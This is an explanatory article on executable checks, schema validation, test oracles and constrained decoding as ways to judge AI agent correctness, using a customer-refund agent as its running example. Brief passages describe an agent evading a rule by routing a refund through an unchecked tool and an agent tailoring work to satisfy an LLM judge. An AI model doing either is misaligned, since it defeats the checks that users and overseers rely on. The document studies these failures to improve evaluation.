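# Rule-based and executable checks as feedback on AI agent correctness

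## What a check is and what it reads

An executable check is a computer program that inspects an AI agent's work and decides whether it meets a stated requirement. Most kinds of check existed before AI agents. A schema validator tests whether structured data has the required fields, types and permitted values. A type checker examines source code, without running it, for values used in ways that their declared types do not allow. A linter also examines source code without running it, but looks for patterns that a rule forbids. A contract states conditions that must hold before an action, after it or throughout a run. A scoring script inspects the finished work and gives it a pass, a fail or a number. These checks do not rely on the opinion of a person or a language model, so they tend to use few resources and be easy to repeat. However, a program can test only what somebody wrote down beforehand,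 and only against the part of the agent's work that it can read.

### The agent and the record of its run

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model receives a request and writes a call to a tool, such as a database query or an edit to a file. Software called the harness executes the call and returns the result, and the model then writes another call or stops. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) treats the model and harness as one unit because any test of an agent exercises both.

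Suppose an online shop uses such an agent for customer service. A customer paid $80 for order A17, returned one item worth $30 and wants a refund for it. Under shop policy, the agent must check the customer's identity before refunding anything and must not refund more than the customer paid. The correct result is a single refund of $30 in the shop's database.

The trace of this run is the complete record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The final state is what the database, files or application contain when the run ends, regardless of what the agent reports. Many runs also produce an artifact, which is something for a person or another program to use, such as code, a file or a message. Here the artifact is the agent's closing message to the customer.

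These parts of the record can conflict. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the refund agent can write that $30 is on its way after the payment system has rejected its refund call, and a check that reads only the message would pass that run.

A check of the final state can also miss errors. A $30 refund looks the same in the database whether the agent checked the customer's identity before paying, after paying or never. Only the trace shows the order of events, but a check can misinterpret the trace too. Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, a system for assessing agents that change stored data, describes a run in which the caller was a user named alice, but the agent's first request to resolve a ticket listed "audit" as the resolver. The simulated system refused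 the request, and its state did not change. The agent then repeated the request with the right name and resolved the ticket. A check that counted every requested action as executed would report a forbidden change that never happened, while a check of the final state alone would miss the attempt.

### From the record to a verdict

A check is a function *c* that reads some part *v*(*r*) of the full record *r* of a run and returns one of four verdicts: pass, fail, not applicable, or could not be determined. If two runs differ only outside the part that the check reads, a deterministic check gives both the same verdict. For example, a script that reads only the table of refunds cannot distinguish a run with an identity check from a run without one. Fixing this requires giving the script more of the record, not improving its logic.

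Pass and fail need little explanation. "Not applicable" means that the rule had nothing to judge: a customer who only asks about opening hours gives the rule on identity checks no work to do. "Could not be determined" means that the rule did apply but the evidence ran out, perhaps because the query for the refund record timed out. Tools for code analysis have kept these cases apart for years. SARIF, a file format that the standards body OASIS publishes for the results of such tools, has a value for each:

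- "pass": the tool evaluated the rule and found no problem.
- "notApplicable": the tool did not evaluate the rule, because the rule does not apply to the target. The specification's example is a rule for 32-bit programs and a 64-bit file.
- "open": the tool evaluated the rule and lacked the information to decide. Tools that work by proof need this value, since they sometimes can prove neither a violation nor its absence.
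- "review": a person has to look.

A result that carries no such value at all counts as a fail.

A checker that cannot return an undetermined verdict may fail runs that met the requirements, as happened in one of Gao's experiments. It used 192 runs of product-return tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. With full evidence, 187 runs met the requirements for the return and 5 violated them. Gao then removed required fields from copies of the evidence without changing the runs. The plain checker returned a fail for all 192 copies, while a version that first tested whether the evidence was complete returned "unknown" for all 192. Missing evidence can also lead a checker to pass a run. For example, a script that searches a log for forbidden refunds will find none if the log failed to load, so it will pass the run.

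Keeping the undetermined runs separate also makes it possible to bound the success rate. With *n*₊ passes and *n*? undetermined runs out of *N*, the rate lies between *n*₊/*N* and (*n*₊ + *n*?)/*N*, as long as each undetermined run did either pass or fail and the evidence just doesn't show which. When Gao withheld the evidence for 96 of the 192 runs, the evidence for the other 96 established 92 successes, which puts the rate between 47.9% and 97.9%. That range is very wide, but it contains the 97.4% that the full evidence supports.

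The condition about a hidden right answer can fail. In another of Gao's studies, 30 completed runs gave 23 passes, 2 fails and 5 unresolved verdicts, so the pass rate ranges from 76.7% to 93.3% depending on how the unresolved runs are counted. In those 5 runs, the agent asked a clarifying question but received no trusted reply, so the contents of a correct document were never settled. Gao presents the range as a count of labels and does not claim that a true success rate lies within it.

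A check can return "not applicable" even when the fault it is meant to catch is present, and counting that result as a pass hides the fault. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) planted defects in scoring programs to find out whether a set of checks would catch them. One check tested whether a scorer that hits an internal error restores the database and reports the error. One of the planted defects made the scorer suppress the error silently, so the check's precondition was never met and it returned "not applicable". The refund agent could avoid a rule in a similar way. If the rule on identity checks applies only to runs that call the refund tool, and the agent pays the customer through a general tool for editing accounts, the check finds no refund call and returns "not applicable".

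### The oracle problem

To reach a verdict, a check needs a source of right answers. In the refund case, somebody worked out from the returned item and the shop's policy that the right result is one refund of $30, and wrote that into the check. Software testers call such a source a test oracle, a term that goes back to William Howden's work in 1978, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the sources testers use. Some testers have a formal specification. Others derive the expected behaviour from something they already have, such as an earlier version of the program. A few faults can be detected without a specification, because a crash, for example, is nearly always wrong. When none of these is enough, a person has to judge whether the result is right.

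Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function that maps what happened in a test to true or false, where "partial" means that it gives no answer for some inputs. They contrast it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always answers correctly and "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". Measured against the ground truth, a check errs when it passes incorrect work (a false acceptance) or fails correct work (a false rejection).

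Let *D*(*a*) mean that the oracle accepts run *a*, and *G*(*a*) that the run is actually correct. An oracle is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), which rules out false acceptances, and complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), which rules out false rejections. It is generally impossible to have both properties, but either is easy to get alone, since a script that fails every run is sound and one that passes every run is complete.

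*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by the testing teacher Cem Kaner, relays Doug Hoffman's argument that nobody can fully specify the state of a system before or after a test. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 passes the obvious test, even if it takes ten hours. A test that expects a printed page within a minute fails a printer that was correctly finishing someone else's long document. Checks on the refund database can make the same mistakes. A script that only looks for some refund on order A17 accepts a wrong refund of $80 or a duplicate refund of $30. A script that compares amounts as text may reject a correct refund stored as "30.00" because it expects "30". Anthropic reports a real case of this type, in which a grader that expected 96.124991… penalised the answer 96.12.

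Hoffman also argues that inspecting a system can change it, and Chen's study contains an example. To work out the expected result, the τ-bench scorer resets the database and replays the reference solution, a known correct sequence of actions. It never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own runner, which uses the verdict and does not read the database again. But Chen's harness scored each run separately after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result, so even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database comparison. The recorded success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%. It fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the recorded tool calls against a clean database, and every label that changed went from pass to fail.

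*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. For each run, the auditors judged whether the agent had really failed, the evaluator had wrongly rejected the run, the task was broken, or the evidence was too thin to tell. This can uncover false rejections but not false acceptances, because the sample contains no passes. Teams that investigate only when a score looks disappointing also miss false acceptances.

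Sometimes it is unclear which error occurred, or whether one did. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model solved a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, through a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer than the expected one, though an airline might well disagree. The program applied its rule correctly, and the dispute is about whose idea of the right result the rule should contain.

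### Programs, language models and people as graders

Anthropic's guide calls anything that scores an agent's work a grader, and sorts graders by who or what does the judging. A code-based grader is a check in the sense used here. A model-based grader, or LLM judge, is a language model instructed to grade another model's work. The table summarizes the guide's comparison.

| Grader | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
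|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Matching text, running tests, static analysis, inspecting the final state, tool calls or length of the trace | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug; verifies specific conditions | Brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern; little nuance; limited on subjective tasks |
| Language model | Scoring against a rubric, comparing two answers, comparing with a reference, polling several judges | Flexible and scalable; captures nuance; handles open-ended tasks and free-form text | Verdicts vary between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration against people |
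| Person | Expert review, crowdsourced judgement, spot checks, A/B tests | The standard for quality; matches expert users; calibrates LLM judges | Expensive and slow; often needs many experts |

This is one company's engineering experience, without measurements to support the individual entries. The word "objective" also needs qualifying, because a program applies the same rule to every run, and if the rule is wrong, the program is wrong every time. Chen's scorer was fast, cheap and reproducible.

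Anthropic's guide advises developers to use code where possible, LLM judges where necessary or where they need flexibility, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. It also suggests letting an LLM judge answer "Unknown", an undetermined verdict, when it lacks information. In the guide's sample evaluation, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code confirms that the database lists the refund as processed and the ticket as resolved, that the agent called the tools for identity verification, refund and confirmation, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. An LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

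One condition in that sample limits the refund to $100. If somebody copied it unchanged for order A17, the check would accept both an $80 refund and a $30 one. The sample is only an illustration, and the limit may suit some other shop. But this mistake would be easy to make, and an LLM judge grading empathy would be unlikely to catch it.

### What happens to the verdict

The same check can serve three purposes. A developer can send its verdict to the agent during the task. For example, if the agent tries to refund $80 and the check rejects the amount, the agent can read the rejection and try again. A developer can also use the verdict as a score after the run, to compare agents or decide whether one is fit for customers. Agents behave differently from run to run, so scoring usually combines several attempts into a measure such as pass@k (at least one success in *k* attempts) or pass^k (success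 in all *k*). Finally, a developer can use the verdict as a reward in training, a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. Suppose the check rejects the correct $30 refund. If the agent receives the verdict as a message, it may pay the customer a second time, which is the kind of fault the check should prevent. If the verdict is used as a score, it makes a good agent look worse than it is, and if it is used as a reward, it discourages the right behaviour. If the check instead accepts an incorrect $80 refund, the agent isn't corrected during the task, and in training it is encouraged to overpay.

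An undetermined verdict also needs different handling depending on how it is used. An agent that receives one as a message can look up the missing record. In a score, undetermined runs widen the range of possible success rates. A training algorithm usually needs a number for every run it learns from, so the developer must either leave an undetermined run out or assign it a value the evidence does not support.

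## Which requirements can be written as a program

Before a developer can write a requirement as a check, someone has to restate it as a condition on data that the agent's run leaves behind. The restatement has to specify which data the program reads, which cases the rule covers or exempts, and what counts as a violation.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-CC, a benchmark that measures whether coding agents follow the written rules of software projects. A language model sorted the rules by whether a program could check them. For each rule, it had to name the file, code change or output that a check would open, and then write down the failure condition. A condition did not count if it needed a word such as "reasonably", "usually" or "appropriate". The test also excluded rules whose scope depends on facts outside the run. For example, a rule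 for first-time contributors may be clear, but nothing in the record shows whether the contributor is new.

Sometimes a check needs data from two states. A regression test, which guards against the return of a bug, should fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. A check that runs the test only on the repaired code cannot distinguish a useful test from one that always passes.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file format for restated rules. Each rule has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect (allow, deny or escalate). In the refund case, the subject is the customer-service agent, the action is issuing a refund, the resource is the order, the condition is that total refunds would exceed the payment, and the effect is to deny. An exception needs an approver, a justification and an expiry. The format makes missing details easier to notice but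 does not supply them. In the paper's abridged schema, the condition can be any text, so "the refund is unreasonable" would be valid even though a program could not evaluate it.

### Five requirements

**"Refund no more than was paid"** can be checked against the shop's database, which holds the payments and refunds. Any order violates the rule if its refunds add up to more than the customer paid. A check that looked at each refund separately would accept an $80 refund on order A17 followed by a $30 one, even if together they exceed the payment. The rule's author also has to decide whether shipping counts as part of the payment and whether goodwill payments are exempt. The rule only limits the total refunded, so a single $80 refund on A17 satisfies it.

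Checking the rule **"verify identity first"** requires the trace, and the rule's author has to define both "verify" and "first". One workable version requires every successful refund call to come after an identity check that succeeded for the customer who placed the order. Without the success condition, a failed identity check would satisfy the rule, and without the customer condition, the agent could verify one person and refund another. A later section covers temporal logic, a notation for rules about order.

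A program can't check the rule "Explain the decision clearly", even with the agent's message in the record, because nobody has defined what an unclear message looks like. Dang and colleagues call this kind of rule a matter of judgment and leave it out of their benchmark. A human reviewer may have no trouble applying it, but would be using their own unwritten standard.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent. The paper gives the example rule "Keep comments that say why a workaround is needed." Suppose a file contains the comment "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections." The agent violates the rule if it keeps the retry and deletes the reason, but complies if it rewrites the comment as "Legacy proxy drops idle connections; retry once". If the check has no copy of the old comment, the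 verdict is undetermined.

The scope, the evidence and the violation are all written down, but an ordinary program still cannot apply the rule, because it would have to recognise that two differently worded sentences give the same reason. A program that compares the text would reject the rewording, while one that only looks for a comment near the retry would accept "Retry once", which gives no reason. Zhou and colleagues give this rule to an LLM judge. A requirement can therefore be written as a program only if its failure condition is written down and a program can compute every term in that condition.

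**"The summary is true."** This requirement fails if any claim in the summary is false, but a program may lack the evidence to check every claim. Once it has found the claim "I refunded $30" in the text, it can compare it with the database. It can't check the claim that the money will arrive within three days, because that depends on a bank whose records the shop does not have. The developer can make part of the requirement checkable by having the agent report the order number and the amount in separate fields, though the rest of the summary remains unchecked.

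### Rice's theorem and finished runs

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. "Behaviour" here means what a program does when it runs, not how its text looks.

The refund rule illustrates the proof. Suppose a tool could always decide correctly whether a given program will ever refund too much. For any program *a* and input *i*, we could write a new program that first runs *a* on *i* with no access to the payment system, and then refunds $100 on an $80 order. The new program refunds too much if and only if *a* stops on *i*, so the tool could determine whether any program stops on any input. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already proved no program can solve.

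Checking a finished run is much easier, because its record is finite and the program only has to add up the refunds in it. The program does not have to predict what the agent would do with another customer, but this also means that a pass on order A17 does not show whether the agent will handle the next order correctly.

Rice's theorem matters more when the agent's work is itself a program. If an agent writes the shop's refund code, a script can run that code on 50 orders, but the theorem covers the question of whether the code is right for every possible order. Even one test may never finish, so developers usually set a time limit, which replaces the requirement "it finishes" with "it finishes within ten seconds". Type checkers and linters examine the text of the code, and they avoid the theorem's limit because some of their answers are allowed to be wrong or too cautious.

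The last three of the five requirements are hard because clarity has no definition, sameness of reason has no formula, and the evidence needed to judge truth is often missing. These difficulties have little to do with the theorem, and a faster computer or a cleverer algorithm for analysing programs would not remove them.

### Reference solutions, proxies and metamorphic relations

When a requirement fails the test, a developer can replace it with something that passes, at a price.

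One option is to replace the vague word "correct" with a comparison to a reference solution, such as the single $30 refund for A17. But a person has to solve every task first, and correct work that differs from the reference fails. The second problem is minor for a refund amount, which has one right value, but major for the workaround comment, which has many acceptable wordings.

Another replacement is a proxy, a visible feature that usually accompanies the property of interest. Dang and colleagues rely on proxies for 529 of their 823 checks. One rule of Django, a web framework, requires the subject line of a commit (a saved set of code changes) to be in the past tense and end with a period. The period is easy to test. For the tense, the check looks at the leading verb and accepts it if it ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms such as "made" and "wrote". Dang and colleagues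 compared this check with a reader's judgement on 3,661 commits, after setting aside 24 whose verb looks the same in both tenses, and found agreement on 3,647. Their other proxies include these:

| Rule | What the program tests | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| matplotlib: imported code must carry a compatible licence | Treats new files in one particular folder as imported code | Misses imported code placed elsewhere |
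| scikit-learn: estimators must inherit from a base class | Treats any new class that defines `fit` as an estimator | Selects other classes with a `fit` method |
| scikit-learn: the reference must list deprecated features | Looks for an edit to the list alongside the deprecation | Accepts an edit that adds the wrong name |

A proxy gives wrong results when the feature it checks doesn't match the property it stands for. For "explain the decision clearly", a developer could require the message to state the amount, name the returned item and stay under 100 words. A confusing message can meet all three requirements, while a clear message of 120 words fails. Whether the proxy is good enough depends on how often such errors occur, which developers can only find out by comparing its results with people's judgments.

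A metamorphic relation lets a tester check a system without knowing the right answer, by comparing several runs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) defines it as an implication over two or more inputs to a system *f*. If a relation *R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) holds between the inputs, then a relation *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)) must hold between the outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the method, gives the example of a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. If a tester replaces a word with a synonym that carries the same sentiment, the system should return the same label.

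A metamorphic relation can also require the output to change in a known way. If the returned item had cost $40 instead of $30, the refund should rise by $10, and a check can test this without knowing either correct amount. The main drawback is that the relation still holds when the agent is wrong in a consistent way, such as always refunding $5 too much. When the relation fails, at least one output is wrong, but the check does not identify which. For example, Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave different answers to two paraphrases of the same logic question, and its first answer was right.

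The relation can also be wrong. Replacing a word with a synonym may change the meaning of a sentence, in which case the output should change too. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations, and found an average failure rate of 18%. They read 937 of the reported violations and found that a substantial share were false alarms, mostly because of limits in applying such relations to natural language. Checking outputs against human labels revealed more faults overall, but the relations revealed some that the labels missed.

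For agents, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares final states instead of wording. A customer who writes "I sent the mug back, please refund me" should cause the same change in the database as one who writes "Refund for the returned mug, please", whatever the agent replies. Gupta gave agents 20 tasks, first in their original form and then with paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, a difference of 14 runs out of 160 at each level. Gupta compared a scoring program's verdicts on the two final states, so somebody still had to specify the right result for each task. A developer without such a program could compare the final states directly, but an agent's results can vary even when the request stays the same, so a single mismatch would not show that the rewording caused it.

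### SWE-CC and the rules of software projects

Dang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 split the contributor documentation of twelve open-source projects into 1,759 rules, each stating a single obligation. Of these, 989 passed the tests for evidence and scope, and 823 of those were mandatory. The model then wrote a checker for each mandatory rule.

The other 166 rules got no checker because they were recommendations. A program could have checked them, but a fail would have meant little because the project allows contributors to depart from the advice. Similar rules can fall into different groups. Django and the mathematics library SymPy limit the first line of a commit message to 72 and 71 characters, respectively, but Dang and colleagues count SymPy's limit as mandatory and Django's as a recommendation because of what the surrounding documentation permits.

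Each checker has a precondition, which selects what the rule applies to, such as every commit the agent made, and a postcondition, which tests whether each selected item follows the rule. If the precondition selects nothing, the verdict is "not applicable", so the agent gets no credit for rules that didn't apply to its work. A checker misses violations if its precondition is too narrow and penalizes the agent for unrelated work if it is too broad. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the checkers. Their average acceptance rate, weighted by project size, was 87.2%. Most of the remaining faults were overly broad preconditions.

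The benchmark tests four models, each in two harnesses, on 500 bug-fixing tasks. In one condition, the agents were given the addresses of the documentation pages and told to look at them first. They fixed between 74.6% and 94.4% of the bugs, depending on the model and harness, but violated 43.1% of the rules that applied and had enough evidence for a verdict. In runs that fixed the bug, 50.3% of the violations showed up only in the trace, so a review of the final code would have missed them.

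Agents broke rules partly because few had seen them. Only 28.9% of runs tried to fetch a policy page, and 12.6% retrieved any policy text. When Dang and colleagues put all the rules in a local file, compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points on average, but agents still broke many of the rules. The best combination of model and harness reached 71.2% compliance.

The overall finding does not seem to depend on the proxies, because restricting the analysis to the 294 exact checks changed compliance rates by at most 4.7 points. The preconditions are a bigger concern, since a checker that selects too much can report violations that did not occur. Compliance was lowest for rules on AI-assisted contributions, at 15.3% in one harness and 20.6% in the other, which Dang and colleagues attribute to agents leaving out required disclosures. However, 18 of the 823 checks concern a human contributor, for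 example a person who certifies having read the change, and most of them are among the 37 checks in this category. An agent working alone cannot pass them, so part of the low score comes from the choice of rules.

An agent can also get a higher compliance rate by doing less. Dang and colleagues describe a one-line commit that triggered six rules and passed all six, while a fuller submission triggered 24 and passed 23. They therefore report how many rules applied alongside the share that passed. Of the 823 rules, 304 never applied in any run, mainly because fixing a bug rarely involves the work they govern.

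### TellOnce and a user's corrections

Project documentation is at least meant to be a set of rules. The corrections that users give an agent in conversation are looser, and Zhou and colleagues had to deal with the ones that no check can handle. After TellOnce has extracted a lasting rule from a correction, it assigns the rule to one of four groups:

- **Executable check.** The rule applies everywhere, has no conditions or exceptions, and a program can compute it directly.
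- **Model-based check.** The rule requires interpretation, so an LLM judge receives the rule, the criteria and the relevant evidence.
- **Guidance only.** The meaning is clear, but the system could not validate a reliable check. The agent sees the rule and nothing enforces it.
- **Inactive.** The meaning is still ambiguous, so the agent does not see the rule.

TellOnce defines its executable group narrowly, covering only required fields in a structured reply, word limits, and comparisons between a recorded field and a fixed value. "Refund no more than was paid" is excluded because the amount paid differs from order to order. This limit is specific to TellOnce, since a few lines of ordinary code can compare two database fields.

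Before TellOnce activates a check, a model writes three to nine example cases, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check must return the expected verdict on every case. In a trial with 31 well-specified rules, Zhou and colleagues judged that 19 could not be reliably decided from what the system observes at run time, and TellOnce correctly wrote no check for any of them. It drafted checks for 11 of the other 12, and 8 of those checks passed every case. Only about a quarter of the 31 rules ended up with a validated check, even with an LLM judge available.

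Zhou and colleagues also tested whether checks change what agents do. They ran six models on 19 coding tasks from one user's history, with 29 preferences that the user had expressed in earlier corrections. Agents that received no rules followed 31.6% of the preferences, and agents that received all the rules as text followed 55.0%. When the system supplied the relevant rules with explicit criteria and checked the agents' behaviour against them, agents followed 70.1%. Selecting the relevant rules without adding checks gave 54.0%, so the selection does not explain the gain. The gain could come from the explicit criteria, the checking or both, because the experiment did not test them separately.

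In a larger evaluation, three simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase. Zhou and colleagues then measured how often the agents violated the users' preferences on new tasks. The table compares agents that received the selected rules as text with agents that also had checks and requests for revision.

| Benchmark | Model | Violations, rules as text | Violations, rules and checks |
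|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena (travel planning) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena (travel planning) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena (travel planning) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Checks cut the violation rate by about 15 percentage points on ClawArena and very little on the travel tasks, where the text alone had already prevented most violations. Task scores hardly changed. There were only three simulated users, and results varied a lot between them. GPT-6 Luna served as the LLM judge inside TellOnce and also scored the violations at the end. The scorer was not told which system had produced the work, but if the model misreads a preference, it may do so in both roles. An agent that revised its work to satisfy the judge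 would then be scored as more compliant than the user would find it.

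## Schema validation of tool calls and outputs

A tool call contains the tool's name and its arguments, usually in JSON, a format that pairs field names with values. The tool is ordinary software, so it needs the right fields, with exact names and values of the right type. JSON Schema is a notation for describing which JSON is acceptable. A validator compares a call with the schema and returns a pass or a list of errors.

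### A schema for the refund call

The shop could describe the arguments of its refund tool like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z][0-9]+$"},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 500},
    "reason": {"enum": ["returned_item", "damaged_item", "late_delivery"]}
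  }
}
```

A call must contain an order number, an amount and a reason, and no other fields. The order number must be a capital letter followed by digits. The amount must be a number above 0 and no higher than 500, the most this shop refunds in one call. The reason must be one of the three listed values.

JSON Schema permits extra fields unless the schema's author forbids them, which matters most when a field is optional. If extra fields are allowed, a call that misspells an optional `note` field as `noet` will pass validation, and the tool will never receive the note.

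Suppose the agent makes four calls for order A17, all with the reason `returned_item`:

| Amount in the call | Verdict | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `"amuont": 30` | Fail | `amount` is missing, and the schema does not permit `amuont` |
| `"amount": "30"` | Fail | The quotation marks make the value text |
| `"amount": 300` | Pass | A number between 0 and 500 |
| `"amount": 80` | Pass | A number between 0 and 500 |

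Both calls that pass validation contain a wrong refund amount. The correct amount, $30, appears only in the two calls that fail. Rejecting those two is still right, because the payment system may not be able to execute them.

The validator uses only the call and the schema, and neither contains the customer's payment, the price of the returned item, any earlier refund or the result of the identity check. The order number A99 would pass even if no such order existed. Software could look up the payment and set the schema's maximum refund for this order to $80, which would block the $300 refund but still allow the $80 one. The later section on contracts covers limits that depend on stored data.

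### Validation after generation

A harness can let the model finish its call and then validate the call against a schema. If the call fails validation, the harness returns the error message, for example that `amount` must be a number, and the model tries again. This works with any model, but each retry requires another model call. The developer also has to limit the number of attempts, because the model may keep producing invalid calls.

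A validator can also narrow the model's choices. *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) splits a long list of tools into groups and has the model attempt a call from each group. A validator discards calls with unknown tool names, missing or invented arguments, or values of the wrong type. The model then makes its final call using only the tools whose calls passed, without seeing any error messages. With 20 candidate tools, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, from 29.5% to 54.6% across two benchmarks. The gain may come partly from the shorter lists, so it does not measure the effect of validation alone.

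### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding stops the model from writing a malformed call in the first place. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how common serving software enforces a schema by masking tokens:

1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a state machine. Each state represents a position in a valid call, such as the point just after `"amount":`, and determines which tokens may come next.
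2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
3. The software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, and the state machine moves to its next state.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until the call is complete.

If *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for token *x*, and *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens, masking changes *p*(*x*) to *p*(*x*)/*Z* for permitted tokens and to 0 for the rest. Suppose that after `"amount":` the model assigns 60% to a quotation mark, 25% to `30`, 10% to `80` and 5% to other forbidden tokens. Masking leaves only `30` and `80`, so *Z* is 35%, and their probabilities become 71% and 29%. This prevents the model from writing the amount as text, but it can still write 80 even if the correct amount is 30.

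Masking can also change what the call means. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that masking blocks immediate violations without considering where the permitted tokens lead. Suppose the model is about to give the reason as `refund_for_delay`, which is not on the list. The mask permits the token `re` because `returned_item` starts with it, but the model can then only complete `returned_item`. The call records a returned item when the model was describing a late parcel. Choosing among complete valid calls according to the model's probability for each would reduce this problem, but doing so exactly is computationally intractable.

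A schema meant for an agent's final answer can prevent tool calls. Li and colleagues saw this in a production system whose model opened each tool call with a tag in angle brackets. The developers had also imposed a JSON schema on the output, and the mask that enforced it kept the model from generating the tag. The agent stopped calling tools but kept producing valid JSON. A refund agent with this fault could report a refund in valid JSON without calling the payment system. Li and colleagues restored the tool calls by letting the model use its tools first and applying the schema only to a second pass that writes the answer.

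Masking itself adds fairly little time. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a slowdown by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on two models with 8 billion parameters. The time needed to compile a schema also depends on the library. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the model. Developers can also use constrained decoding to enforce a programming language's type rules, as the next section describes.

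### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark for tool calling, tests whether calls are correct as well as valid. Each task comes with an expected function and arguments. The checker parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure with the function's name at the top and each argument's name and value below it, and compares this tree with the expected call. Parsing removes differences in spacing, but a call that refunds $80 fails if the expected amount is $30.

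The checker compares trees without executing the call. An evaluator could instead run the refund against a copy of the shop's systems and inspect the database afterwards. This would show whether the payment system accepts the call, and it could give credit to a different call with the same effect, such as one that refunds the item by its product number. However, it requires a working copy of every tool and a database that the evaluator can reset. Comparing trees requires neither, but like other comparisons with a reference solution, it can fail a correct call.

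Verma ran models on version 4 of the leaderboard with and without schema constraints. Each of the five runs included 40 tasks that required a tool, for a total of 200 calls per model and condition.

| Model | Valid format, no constraint | Valid format, schema | Correct call, no constraint | Correct call, schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
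| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |

The schema did not improve accuracy where the format was already valid. For Qwen3-8B, validity rose by 15.5 percentage points (31 calls) and accuracy by 5.5 (11 calls). Verma suggests that the schema fixed the format of calls that were otherwise right. The published results do not track individual calls, so some wrong calls may have become right and some right ones wrong.

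The leaderboard also includes requests that no available tool can serve, where the model should not call anything. Without a schema constraint, Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5% of these cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. A validator would accept Mistral's unnecessary calls if they were well formed.

Verma excluded a fourth model because the parser could not read its format. The parser treated the model's calls as invalid and its unreadable output as a decision not to call a tool, so the model's 97.5% score for withholding calls was meaningless.

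### The Constraint Tax

Constraints can also make a model's answers worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, defines the tax as the accuracy a model loses under a constraint, compared with a baseline on the same problems. If accuracy rises, the tax is zero.

The clearest case is a calendar task that Ray gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 200 examples in each condition. The model had to take a meeting's duration, attendee, topic, date and time from the request and put them into a tool call. When Ray only asked for JSON in the prompt, all 200 calls were valid and 183 (91.5%) were correct. When Ray enforced the same structure through constrained decoding, all 200 were again valid but only 96 (48.0%) were correct, a drop of 43.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 36.0 to 51.0).

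Ray calls this measure executable accuracy, but the checker compares the tool's name and five arguments with the expected values, much as the leaderboard does, without running a calendar. All 104 failures under the constraint had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. In one, a request for 30 minutes became a call for 180, which was valid because the schema accepted any whole number from 1 upwards. The experiment does not explain why the duration field went wrong, and errors so concentrated in one field of one schema are weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost elsewhere.

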